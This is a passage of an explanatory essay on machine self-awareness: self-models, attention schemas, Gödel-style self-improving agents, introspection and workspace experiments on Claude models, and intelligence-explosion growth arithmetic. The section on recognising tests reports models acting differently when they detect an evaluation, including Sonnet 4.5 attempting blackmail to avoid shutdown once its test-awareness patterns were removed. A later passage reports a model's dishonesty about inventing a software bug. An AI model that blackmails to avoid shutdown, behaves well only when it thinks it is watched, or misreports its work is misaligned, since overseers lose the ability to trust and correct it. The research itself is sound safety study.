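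The computation added by the extra outputs can be calculated from the network's design. The largest digit network has about 407,000 connections, linking 784 pixels to 512 hidden units and those units to 10 outputs. Predicting all 512 hidden units adds 512 × 512, or about 262,000, connections, so each pass takes about 64 per cent more arithmetic. With 64 hidden units, the increase is only 8 per cent. The extra outputs can be removed after training, as Premakumar and colleagues did before measuring complexity, so the trained network need not do the additional arithmetic.

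Without its extra outputs, the "simpler" network still has as many connections as one that never modelled itself, so it takes just as much arithmetic to run unless someone removes the connections that no longer matter. The digit network's self-model is also very weak. Its extra outputs are connected directly to the hidden units they are supposed to predict, so copying the values would give a perfect score. The experiment is good evidence that self-prediction changes a network, but the self-model includes no knowledge of the network's abilities or situation.

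### Models of attention

A more selective kind of self-model represents only what a system is attending to. In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control that attention. Graziano also uses the theory to explain subjective experience. Experiments with artificial agents have tested the claim about control.

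In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke and Doerig (2024) trained an agent to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment. They gave it spare network capacity with no assigned purpose, and it developed an attention schema, a model of its own attention, by itself. The spare capacity helped most when the agent was least certain where its attention was, so the self-model justified the extra computation only when attention was hard to track.

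In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five designs in two cooperative games. In one, agents tried to keep ghosts out of view, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. One design had only an attention module, and the other four combined it in different ways with a small network with memory. In the attention schema design, that network learned to predict the result of the agent's attention and could switch parts of the attention off. This design earned the highest rewards across ten training runs with different random starting points, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

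A later paper, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024), tested whether modelling one's own attention helps with understanding others. The researchers trained networks on 1,912 images to tell two kinds of object apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Networks with an attention schema also had to predict their own attention, which counted for 5 per cent of the training objective. One network, the sender, then sorted pictures while the researchers recorded its attention. A second network, the receiver, had to tell those recordings from scrambled copies. The researchers retrained only the receiver's final layers, on 1,314 examples, and tested it on another 146.

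Receivers with a schema judged attention more accurately, and senders with a schema were easier to judge. The second finding fits Premakumar's, since training a network to predict itself seems to make it more predictable to others too. Pairs of agents with schemas were also better at painting a scene together. Farrell and colleagues found no such improvement on tasks that didn't involve another agent's attention, so the extra parts weren't making the networks better at everything.

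These results all concern self-models in the engineering sense. The agents represented their own attention and used that representation, but nobody asked them to report on it or tested whether they experienced anything. The tasks were small and took little computation.

### Why proving an improvement takes so long

The most thorough self-model anyone has proposed also requires the most computation. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

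The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world. A proof searcher runs alongside it, using axioms, or starting assumptions, about the hardware, the environment, the machine's goal and its initial code. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now will achieve more than keeping the current program. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

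If the program is left unchanged, it can still search for a better rewrite later. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for whatever rewrite the search might otherwise find. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the goal and the axioms.

The difficulty is finding the proof. A searcher that tries every possible proof in order of length needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the one it is looking for. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a long proof. It gives each program a share of the time according to its probability, which falls with every added instruction. If there are K possible instructions, a program of length l has probability K^-l, and a program that needs f steps to write its proof succeeds after roughly:

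f ÷ K^-l = f × K^l steps

Suppose there are ten possible instructions, and the right program is 20 instructions long and runs for a million steps. The search takes about 10^26 steps. A computer as fast as El Capitan, doing one step per operation, would need almost two years. If the right program were 30 instructions long, the search would take about 18 billion years.

In theory this search is as efficient as possible, because K^l does not depend on how hard the problem is and the usual measure of efficiency ignores constant factors. But the search still takes that time, and Schmidhuber notes that related methods have constant slowdowns far larger than 10^1000. His machine could rewrite its own searcher to remove such a slowdown, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow searcher.

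Some improvements are also easier to prove than others. Schmidhuber points out that a proof only has to show which option is better, not exactly how good either one is. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time it takes to install the change, because that follows mostly from the code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case. Even a tool for running tests can confuse a programming agent built on a language model if the tool was designed for a different setup, and nobody knows how to derive from axioms whether a given tool will help.

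Gödel's results also set a limit that more computing power can't remove. Any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is useful, even one that would work.

Schmidhuber calls the machine self-aware in the sense that "its entire behavior is open to self-introspection" and the machine can change all of that behavior. This is about as complete as a self-model can get, but it doesn't imply that the machine has experiences. The computation goes mainly into proving things about the code, since storing a description of the code takes little.

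### Testing changes instead

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which attempts a set of programming problems. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent on one benchmark descended from two versions that had done worse than their parents.

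After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The SWE-bench scores for the best agents are based on 200 problems, so chance could easily move them by a few points but not by 30. The changes also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system hadn't used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

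A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per round. Testing evidently uses most of the computation, because trying one agent on 60 problems costs about $350 and many agents failed or stopped after an earlier stage of ten problems. Two simpler versions of the system cost about $10,000 each. One always used the original agent to make the changes, and its progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change held back all later agents. Both scored lower than the full system, but the full system also cost more than twice as much.

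Some of the gain came from using more computation per problem. The improved agents learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better agents generally cost more to run. Other changes improved the agents' tools, for example by letting them edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it.

The system is much less self-referential than its name suggests. It never changes the language model, and it can't alter the procedure that picks agents from the archive. The agent also relies on a separate model, OpenAI's o1, to diagnose its failures. o1 reads the agent's code and the record of a failed attempt, then suggests one improvement for the agent to carry out. This isn't introspection, because anyone with the files could know the same things about the system.

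In Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), Will Wright, the creator of the Sims games, predicted that self-improvement would follow once machines became self-aware. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code, but its self-awareness was limited to the information a programmer could get from reading a program and its error logs.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of whole families of agents to guide its search. The survey also describes Gödel Agent as having "self-awareness", using the word for a program's ability to inspect and change its own running code.

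### A summary instead of a copy

If self-awareness required a system to simulate itself, the computation would at least double. A complete simulation would need even more, because it would have to include the part of the system doing the simulating, and so on without end. A system using all its memory would also have no room for a complete, current record of that memory.

Schmidhuber's machine avoids this problem because its axioms describe its initial code, a finite text that the program can store like any other data. It doesn't run a second copy of itself. It still can't fully determine its current state. Reading the clock takes time, so the reading is slightly out of date when the program uses it, and some other values can't be deduced at all.

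A useful self-model can leave out almost all the detail of the system it describes. A person can know that they are tired without knowing what any neuron is doing. For a language model, one useful summary would be an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and calculating that estimate would count as introspection. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce a token. If a weighted sum of 10,000 internal values gives a good estimate, calculating it takes 20,000 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the total.

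A summary saves computation by leaving things out, so it will sometimes be wrong. Designers or a training process must also identify which internal values are worth summarising, and that may take far more computation than using the summary afterwards.

Planning with a self-model can also take a lot of computation. If a robot simulates a hundred possible actions before each movement, it has to run the simulation a hundred times, even if the part that represents the robot is small. Moravec's third generation of robots needed so much computing power for this kind of simulation. The computation needed for self-awareness therefore depends much more on how a system uses its self-model than on having one.

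### Fish in front of mirrors

Some animals with very small brains may have a model of their own bodies. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked the faces of unconscious chimpanzees and gave them a mirror when they woke. The chimpanzees touched the marks on their own faces, which suggested that they recognised themselves. Most species fail this test.

In 2019 Masanori Kohda and his colleagues reported that the cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, could pass a version of the mirror test. They injected a coloured mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats after looking at their reflections. They did not do this when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror.

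Gallup and other critics objected that the mark looked like a parasite, which a cleaner wrasse is strongly inclined to notice, and that the injection might have irritated the skin. Kohda's group tested 14 more fish in 2022. All of them scraped at a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror, which makes irritation an unlikely explanation. Seeing another fish with the same mark didn't cause scraping. Blue and green marks had no effect, so the resemblance to a parasite matters.

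Kohda and his colleagues argue that scientists must either accept some self-awareness in fish or reconsider what the mirror test measures. The primatologist Frans de Waal suggested a middle position, that self-recognition comes in degrees and the fish have less of it than apes do. Even on the most generous reading, the fish match a reflection to their own bodies, which is a self-model but doesn't show that they can report their internal states or have experiences.

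If the generous reading is right, self-awareness takes little computation. A cleaner wrasse's brain probably weighs no more than the 0.1 grams that Moravec gives for a goldfish's. By his scaling, that much tissue is equivalent to 5,000 to 7,000 MIPS, about what he allowed for his first generation of robots and roughly a thousandth of what he allowed for the third. The same tissue also has to control swimming, feeding and everything else the fish does, so self-recognition can use only part of it.

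## Does self-awareness make a system more intelligent?

If a small fish can recognise itself in a mirror, a simple self-model is not enough for general intelligence, though it could still be necessary. Vinge expected machines to become aware and superhumanly intelligent together, but researchers disagree about whether awareness and intelligence are connected.

### Why the two might go together

In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) noted that machines in films often become self-aware and outwit people at the same time, and asked whether the connection is real. They looked only at access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for having information available for reasoning and guiding speech and action. They measured intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills with little experience or built-in knowledge.

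Juliani and colleagues combined global workspace theory and attention schema theory with a third, information generation theory, in which the brain produces coherent sequences of imagined experience. They argue that people need the abilities described by all three theories for mental time travel, imagining oneself in the past or a possible future. The brain generates the scenes, the workspace holds and combines the parts that matter, and the attention schema directs the process. People can then prepare for situations they have never met, such as flying to the Moon, so they need fewer real attempts to learn.

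Other animals seem to do this less well. Rats' brains replay routes the rats have taken and sometimes play out routes they might take, but mostly within their present surroundings. Great apes have chosen a tool up to an hour before they could use it, even when offered a smaller reward immediately. Nobody knows whether they imagined using the tool or had simply learned to associate it with the reward.

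This is a good argument that imagined experience helps learning, but it shows less about consciousness. Block's definition of access consciousness already includes reasoning and guiding action, so a system with more of it is almost bound to do better at flexible tasks. The argument also doesn't rule out a different design that learns just as quickly.

In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum start from the limits on what a machine can compute and describe the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model based on the global workspace. Limited resources favour such a design because a shared store reduces communication between modules, as it did in the networks of Goyal and colleagues. The Blums' *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) formally defines "conscious awareness" within the model. They had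 previously used the phrase for what they now call "conscious attention". A machine that meets the definition is conscious in their sense, but it may not have experiences or be unusually intelligent.

More intelligent animals may also have richer experience, which is some evidence of a link between the two. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that this evidence is partly circular, because people judge which animals are conscious partly by how intelligent they seem. Even if the correlation is real, it could be an accident of evolution.

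### Intelligence without experience

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, separates consciousness from behaviour. It measures consciousness as Φ (phi), roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole rather than separately. Φ depends on a system's physical structure, so two systems can behave identically and have very different values of Φ. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that the theory contradicts functionalism, the view that anything with the right functions has a mind. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept that a digital simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

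In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, compared a simple system with a basic computer that simulated it exactly. They found that, according to integrated information theory, the two would have different kinds of consciousness. They concluded that a computer could in principle match a person's behaviour without having the person's experience. This conclusion depends on the theory, which remains disputed.

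The neuroscientist Anil Seth also separates intelligence from consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that it depends on being a living organism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but would become more plausible if AI systems became more like brains or living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

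The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that people who think computers have the wrong substrate don't always make clear which biological property matters or why. In one version of the view, computers can't be conscious because they can't reach some kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. This version links consciousness to ability, so its defenders have to name something computers will never be able to do.

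The arguments for and against a link conflict less than they seem to. Tononi and Seth are discussing phenomenal consciousness, and Juliani and colleagues don't claim that it improves intelligence. Juliani and colleagues even grant that there could be beings who act exactly like people but experience nothing. If such beings are possible, a lack of experience wouldn't stop a machine from being intelligent. The argument from hardware therefore needs, at most, the kinds of self-awareness that affect what a system can do, such as a self-model or introspection.

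### Planting a concept in a language model

Nobody designed today's language models to be self-aware, so they are a useful test of whether those kinds of self-awareness develop anyway. Asking a model about its inner life isn't enough, because it was trained on many human descriptions of inner lives and can imitate them. So in 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed too.

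Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when asking it to talk about a particular word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. In a separate conversation, he told the model that he might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept. It also had to report the detection before using the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

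Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. When he planted nothing, none of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The planted patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the successes.

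The model did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey planted concepts and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. The experiments also don't show that the model represents its own thought as a thought, which he considers part of introspective awareness and tested for only indirectly.

Another of his experiments is closer to a task a model might need to do. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model said the word was intentional and defended it. To make this mistake, the model must have consulted a trace of its earlier state and not just reread the text.

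Later work has confirmed the basic result but supports a narrower interpretation of it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the planted-concept experiment on large open models. The models could tell that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably say what it was, and their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect a planted concept than to name it correctly. This still counts as introspection, but of a very limited kind that looks more like an alarm going off than a person reading their own thoughts.

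*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in the assistant role it had learned in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a conversational assistant. Similarly, Lindsey had found that the base models he tested, which had not been through post-training, generally gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

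### A workspace nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models develop a global workspace, which is more basic than introspection, without one in their design. Like Lindsey, they worked at Anthropic, mainly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method finds the patterns of activity that make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's later outputs, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out patterns that make a word more likely in general, rather than only in one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and about 25 of the patterns are active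 at once.

The researchers had selected the patterns only for their connection to speech, but the model also used them to reason silently. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time.

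Many routine tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active patterns at every position and tested the model on fourteen tasks. The model's performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review was positive. Its scores on translation, summaries, analogies and questions that need a silent intermediate step fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the strongest version, accuracy on the questions with a silent step fell to nearly zero.

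Anthropic's summary of this, that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", is a little too strong. The model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, so writing can evidently replace some of what the workspace does. A system without much of an internal workspace might therefore still reason well if it could write out its steps.

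A workspace can hold thoughts about spiders as easily as thoughts about the model, so having one is not the same as being self-aware. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, separate the two in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They think a conscious machine would need both global availability, the ability to use a piece of information flexibly for many purposes, and self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. They find good evidence of global availability in Claude, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

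The signs of self-monitoring appear mainly after post-training. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept usually still appeared in the J-space. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent in the base model. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they haven't ruled out that the instruction alone makes those words appear.

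Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark but list important differences between Claude and a brain: Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little of the looping activity that keeps a thought going in the human workspace.

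### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that a task is a test, is the best-studied kind of knowledge that models have about their own situation. The clues are usually in the task itself, such as a story that is too neat.

Evaluation awareness seems to grow with ability. In 2025 Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger models' activations distinguished tests from ordinary use more clearly. Information in a model's activations doesn't necessarily affect what it does, but Joe Needham and colleagues found in the same year that models could also tell tests from ordinary use when asked. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

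Gurnee and colleagues showed that this knowledge can change behaviour. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 trials the model never tried blackmail, and in 71 per cent of them it mentioned in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model tried blackmail in 13 of 180 trials.

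This matters to anyone who relies on such tests, but it is weak evidence about intelligence. The researchers measured the model's choices, not its abilities, and the patterns they removed describe the situation more than the model itself.

### Cause, effect or common source?

These findings fit at least three explanations. Self-awareness might make models more capable, greater ability might produce self-awareness, or training on human writing might produce both.

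The evidence that self-awareness makes a system more capable is weak. Removing the J-space, the model's workspace, badly damages reasoning, but most of what the workspace holds has nothing to do with the self. Base models already have a workspace but show little sign of self-monitoring. Opus 4.1 failed to identify planted concepts four times out of five, so its other abilities can hardly depend on that skill. Its introspection could be more reliable in ordinary use, which involves nothing like a planted concept.

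Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides the best evidence for a causal effect. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to reflect on what it was doing and which principles applied. Afterwards it behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the patterns for words such as "ethical", "reflection" and "truth", the score rose back to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the original model made no difference. Training a model to reflect can therefore change how it acts, but the experiment showed a change in honesty rather than ability, and many of the removed patterns were for words that concern ethics more than the self.

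The idea that ability brings self-awareness has somewhat more support. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the strongest and most introspective models in Lindsey's experiments, and evaluation awareness grew with model size. However, ability and introspection weren't closely related among Lindsey's other models. Narrow introspection also doesn't require a very capable model. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name planted concepts, including one that didn't appear in its training. Training a skill directly can evidently replace a good deal of general ability.

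Human writing probably explains much of how models talk about themselves. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own "experience" and that of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The model seems to have one general ability to describe experience, presumably learned from people's writing, which it applies to itself and others. But human writing alone doesn't explain accurate introspection. Base models learn from it too and still give false alarms, so post-training seems to make the difference.

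The three explanations may each be right about a different kind of self-awareness. A model's knowledge of its own situation appears to grow with its general ability, the language it uses to describe experience comes from human writing, and its ability to report its internal states reliably depends heavily on post-training. These could all be true without self-awareness being the source of the model's intelligence.

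### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would remove only a model's representations of itself. Researchers could compare its activations when it evaluates its own confidence, plans and mistakes with its activations when it evaluates another agent's. They would then remove the patterns specific to self-evaluation and measure how much performance drops across a wide range of tasks. As a control, they would remove an equal amount of activity that represents the other agent. If self-awareness contributes to ability, removing the self-related patterns should reduce performance more than the control does, especially in long tasks where the model has to detect its own errors.

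Even a large loss wouldn't prove that intelligence needs self-awareness. A trained model may depend on a part that a different model could do without, so researchers would also have to train models from the start with self-related patterns suppressed. To test the role of human writing, they could train another model on text without descriptions of thoughts and feelings. If that model became equally capable but never spoke of an inner life, then other models' talk of one would come from their training text. These experiments would be expensive with large models, and small models might introspect too little for its removal to have a measurable effect.

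Nobody seems to have published the full experiment, but one result from Gurnee and colleagues comes close. They switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between words) that did most to spread J-space content in the workspace layers. The model then reported planted concepts 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Its most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent when they switched off random heads. This is only weak evidence that a model can lose most of its introspection and keep its abilities, because next-word prediction is a poor test of those abilities. Suppressing the J-space also left most such predictions intact, even though it ruined silent reasoning.

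On the evidence so far, engineers don't need to design a self-aware architecture to build very capable systems. Nobody deliberately built a self-model into the systems that saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier and finish tasks lasting many hours. Some kind of workspace does seem to help with reasoning, but training produced one without anyone designing it. Self-monitoring may matter more for work that models still do badly, such as judging the quality of their own research ideas, and nobody has shown that a system could become generally intelligent without it. Step 3 of the argument from hardware can therefore drop the word "self-aware". It then requires only that developers find a way to produce general intelligence. If self-monitoring turns out to be necessary for that, training may produce it, as it produced the workspace.

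## Why would machine intelligence go far beyond the human level?

If developers produce a human-level machine, self-aware or otherwise, step 5 of the argument from hardware still needs a reason why machine intelligence wouldn't stay near that level. The machine could think faster than people do, its owners could run many copies of it, or the owners or the machine itself could find a way to make it think better. Spare hardware can provide the speed and the copies, but it doesn't improve the quality of the machine's thinking.

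Vinge drew this distinction in his 1993 essay. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast and "strong superhumanity" for anything beyond that, though he admitted the latter was hard to describe.

A weakly superhuman mind could still be very powerful. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has more than a century to plan an escape for every hour that passes for them. But speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks. Vinge asked of a dog's mind running very fast, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

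Unlike dogs, people record what they learn and build on it, which is how a thousand years of human living produced printing, calculus and computers. A fast human-level mind could do the same, and it could study how to build better minds. Weak superhumanity might therefore lead to strong superhumanity, but only if that research succeeds.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel described a world of AI scientists working a thousand times faster than people. They suggested that such a scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That is a little optimistic, since Einstein took about nine years to get from leaving school to special relativity, which is more than three days at that speed. They expected improving the mechanisms of thought to be harder than speeding up hardware, and thought it might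 face limits that nobody understands yet.

### How many minds could the spare hardware run?

Suppose, for illustration, that a company owns 200,000 chips that perform about 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 2 × 10^20 in total. The number of minds they could run at human speed depends on how much computation a mind needs:

| FLOP/s for one mind | Minds at human speed |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 200,000 |
| 10^17 | 2,000 |
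| 10^21 | None (one mind at a fifth of human speed) |

Serious estimates of the brain's computation include all three requirements. Depending on which is correct, the same data centre could run as many human minds as a city has people, or be too slow to run even one at normal human speed.

The table covers only arithmetic. A brain-like program would need the memory of about 550 current chips just to store its synapses, so 200,000 chips could hold only about 360 copies. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, all of them together would use less than 0.2 per cent of the available arithmetic. The owner couldn't easily use the rest to run the copies faster, because memory would limit the processors. The chips may also be in use for training new models or serving customers.

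Language models are easier to copy. Their parameters don't change during ordinary use, so many running copies can share one stored set. Copies that each kept learning from their own experience would lose part of that advantage.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated the number of copies without guessing at the brain's speed. They reckoned that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues counted as a researcher's working day:

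10^13 tokens ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

One estimate is that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to this work. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate much of one another's work.

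### Does late software have a more sudden effect?

The amount of spare hardware available when the first human-level program arrives may depend on what delayed the program. Shulman and Sandberg made this their central point in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), and Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build a human-level machine about as soon as the largest computer they can afford can run it. They will have little computing power left to run more copies, and further growth will be limited by the pace at which hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, a hardware overhang (more computing power than the software needs) will build up while they search for the right software, and they can use it as soon as they succeed. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue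 coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

He thought the evidence pointed towards software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. Progress seemed to depend on rare insights that had to come one after another. He suggested that ten thousand people working for a year probably couldn't match a thousand people working for ten.

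This reason for expecting machine intelligence to arrive late also weakens the case that its effect would be sudden. If insights have to come in sequence, adding a million copies of a machine may help no more than adding a million people. Faster thinking would help more, although some experiments would still take as long as before.

Building AI by training also complicates Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can just afford to train a human-level model could run thousands of copies, even if the software came early. But useful abilities have arrived gradually, and companies have run each new model on as many chips as they could buy. The argument therefore fits a sudden discovery better than steady improvement in products. A much better training method could still have a sudden effect, since its owners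 could switch existing data centres over to it.

### Machines that design better machines

The usual explanation of how machines would come to think better, rather than just more or faster, is I. J. Good's idea that machines will design better machines. He concluded in 1965 that once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

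Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far above the human level, so it doesn't cover how a human-level machine would get there. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers addressed this by adding the premise that people will produce the first human-level system by a method they can extend. If extending the method a little produces a slightly better system, that system can take over the work. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible in this sense, because doing more of it doesn't make them smarter. Copying a brain might not be extendible either.

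Models have so far kept improving with more compute and better training methods. Training may work less well above the human level, because models learn so much from human examples. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that are more capable than they are. A model can still learn from its own attempts when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

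Loosemore and Goertzel thought an intelligence explosion had one absolute prerequisite, a machine able to understand its own design. They argued that a general intelligence would have all the intellectual abilities of humans, and since some humans would understand how the machine works, the machine could too. They added that it would have to be as good as an expert AI researcher, and that a machine just clever enough to run a household wouldn't start an explosion.

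A machine could get this kind of self-understanding by reading its own code and documentation, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, without any experience or introspection. The understanding doesn't have to be complete either. Researchers still train better networks even though nobody fully understands how the parameters of a large network produce its answers.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that there is not enough support for the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Suppose, for example, that a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues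 (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise conclude that Good's intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else slows research.

### When does improvement speed itself up?

For software progress to accelerate without more hardware, each improvement has to add enough research power to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that software could improve faster than hardware because better methods can raise performance on existing chips, before factories make new ones.

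Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation from the economics of innovation. It applies once AI systems do all the research. Let A be the quality of the software, and suppose that doubling A doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for accelerating growth is usually written as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β.

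Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these numbers from the history of three areas of AI research. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes only about 76 per cent as long. If the first takes four and a half months, nine take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

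By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. But if λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the one before.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity to do the work grows faster. Research productivity has declined in many industries, and progress has continued only because the number of researchers has grown.

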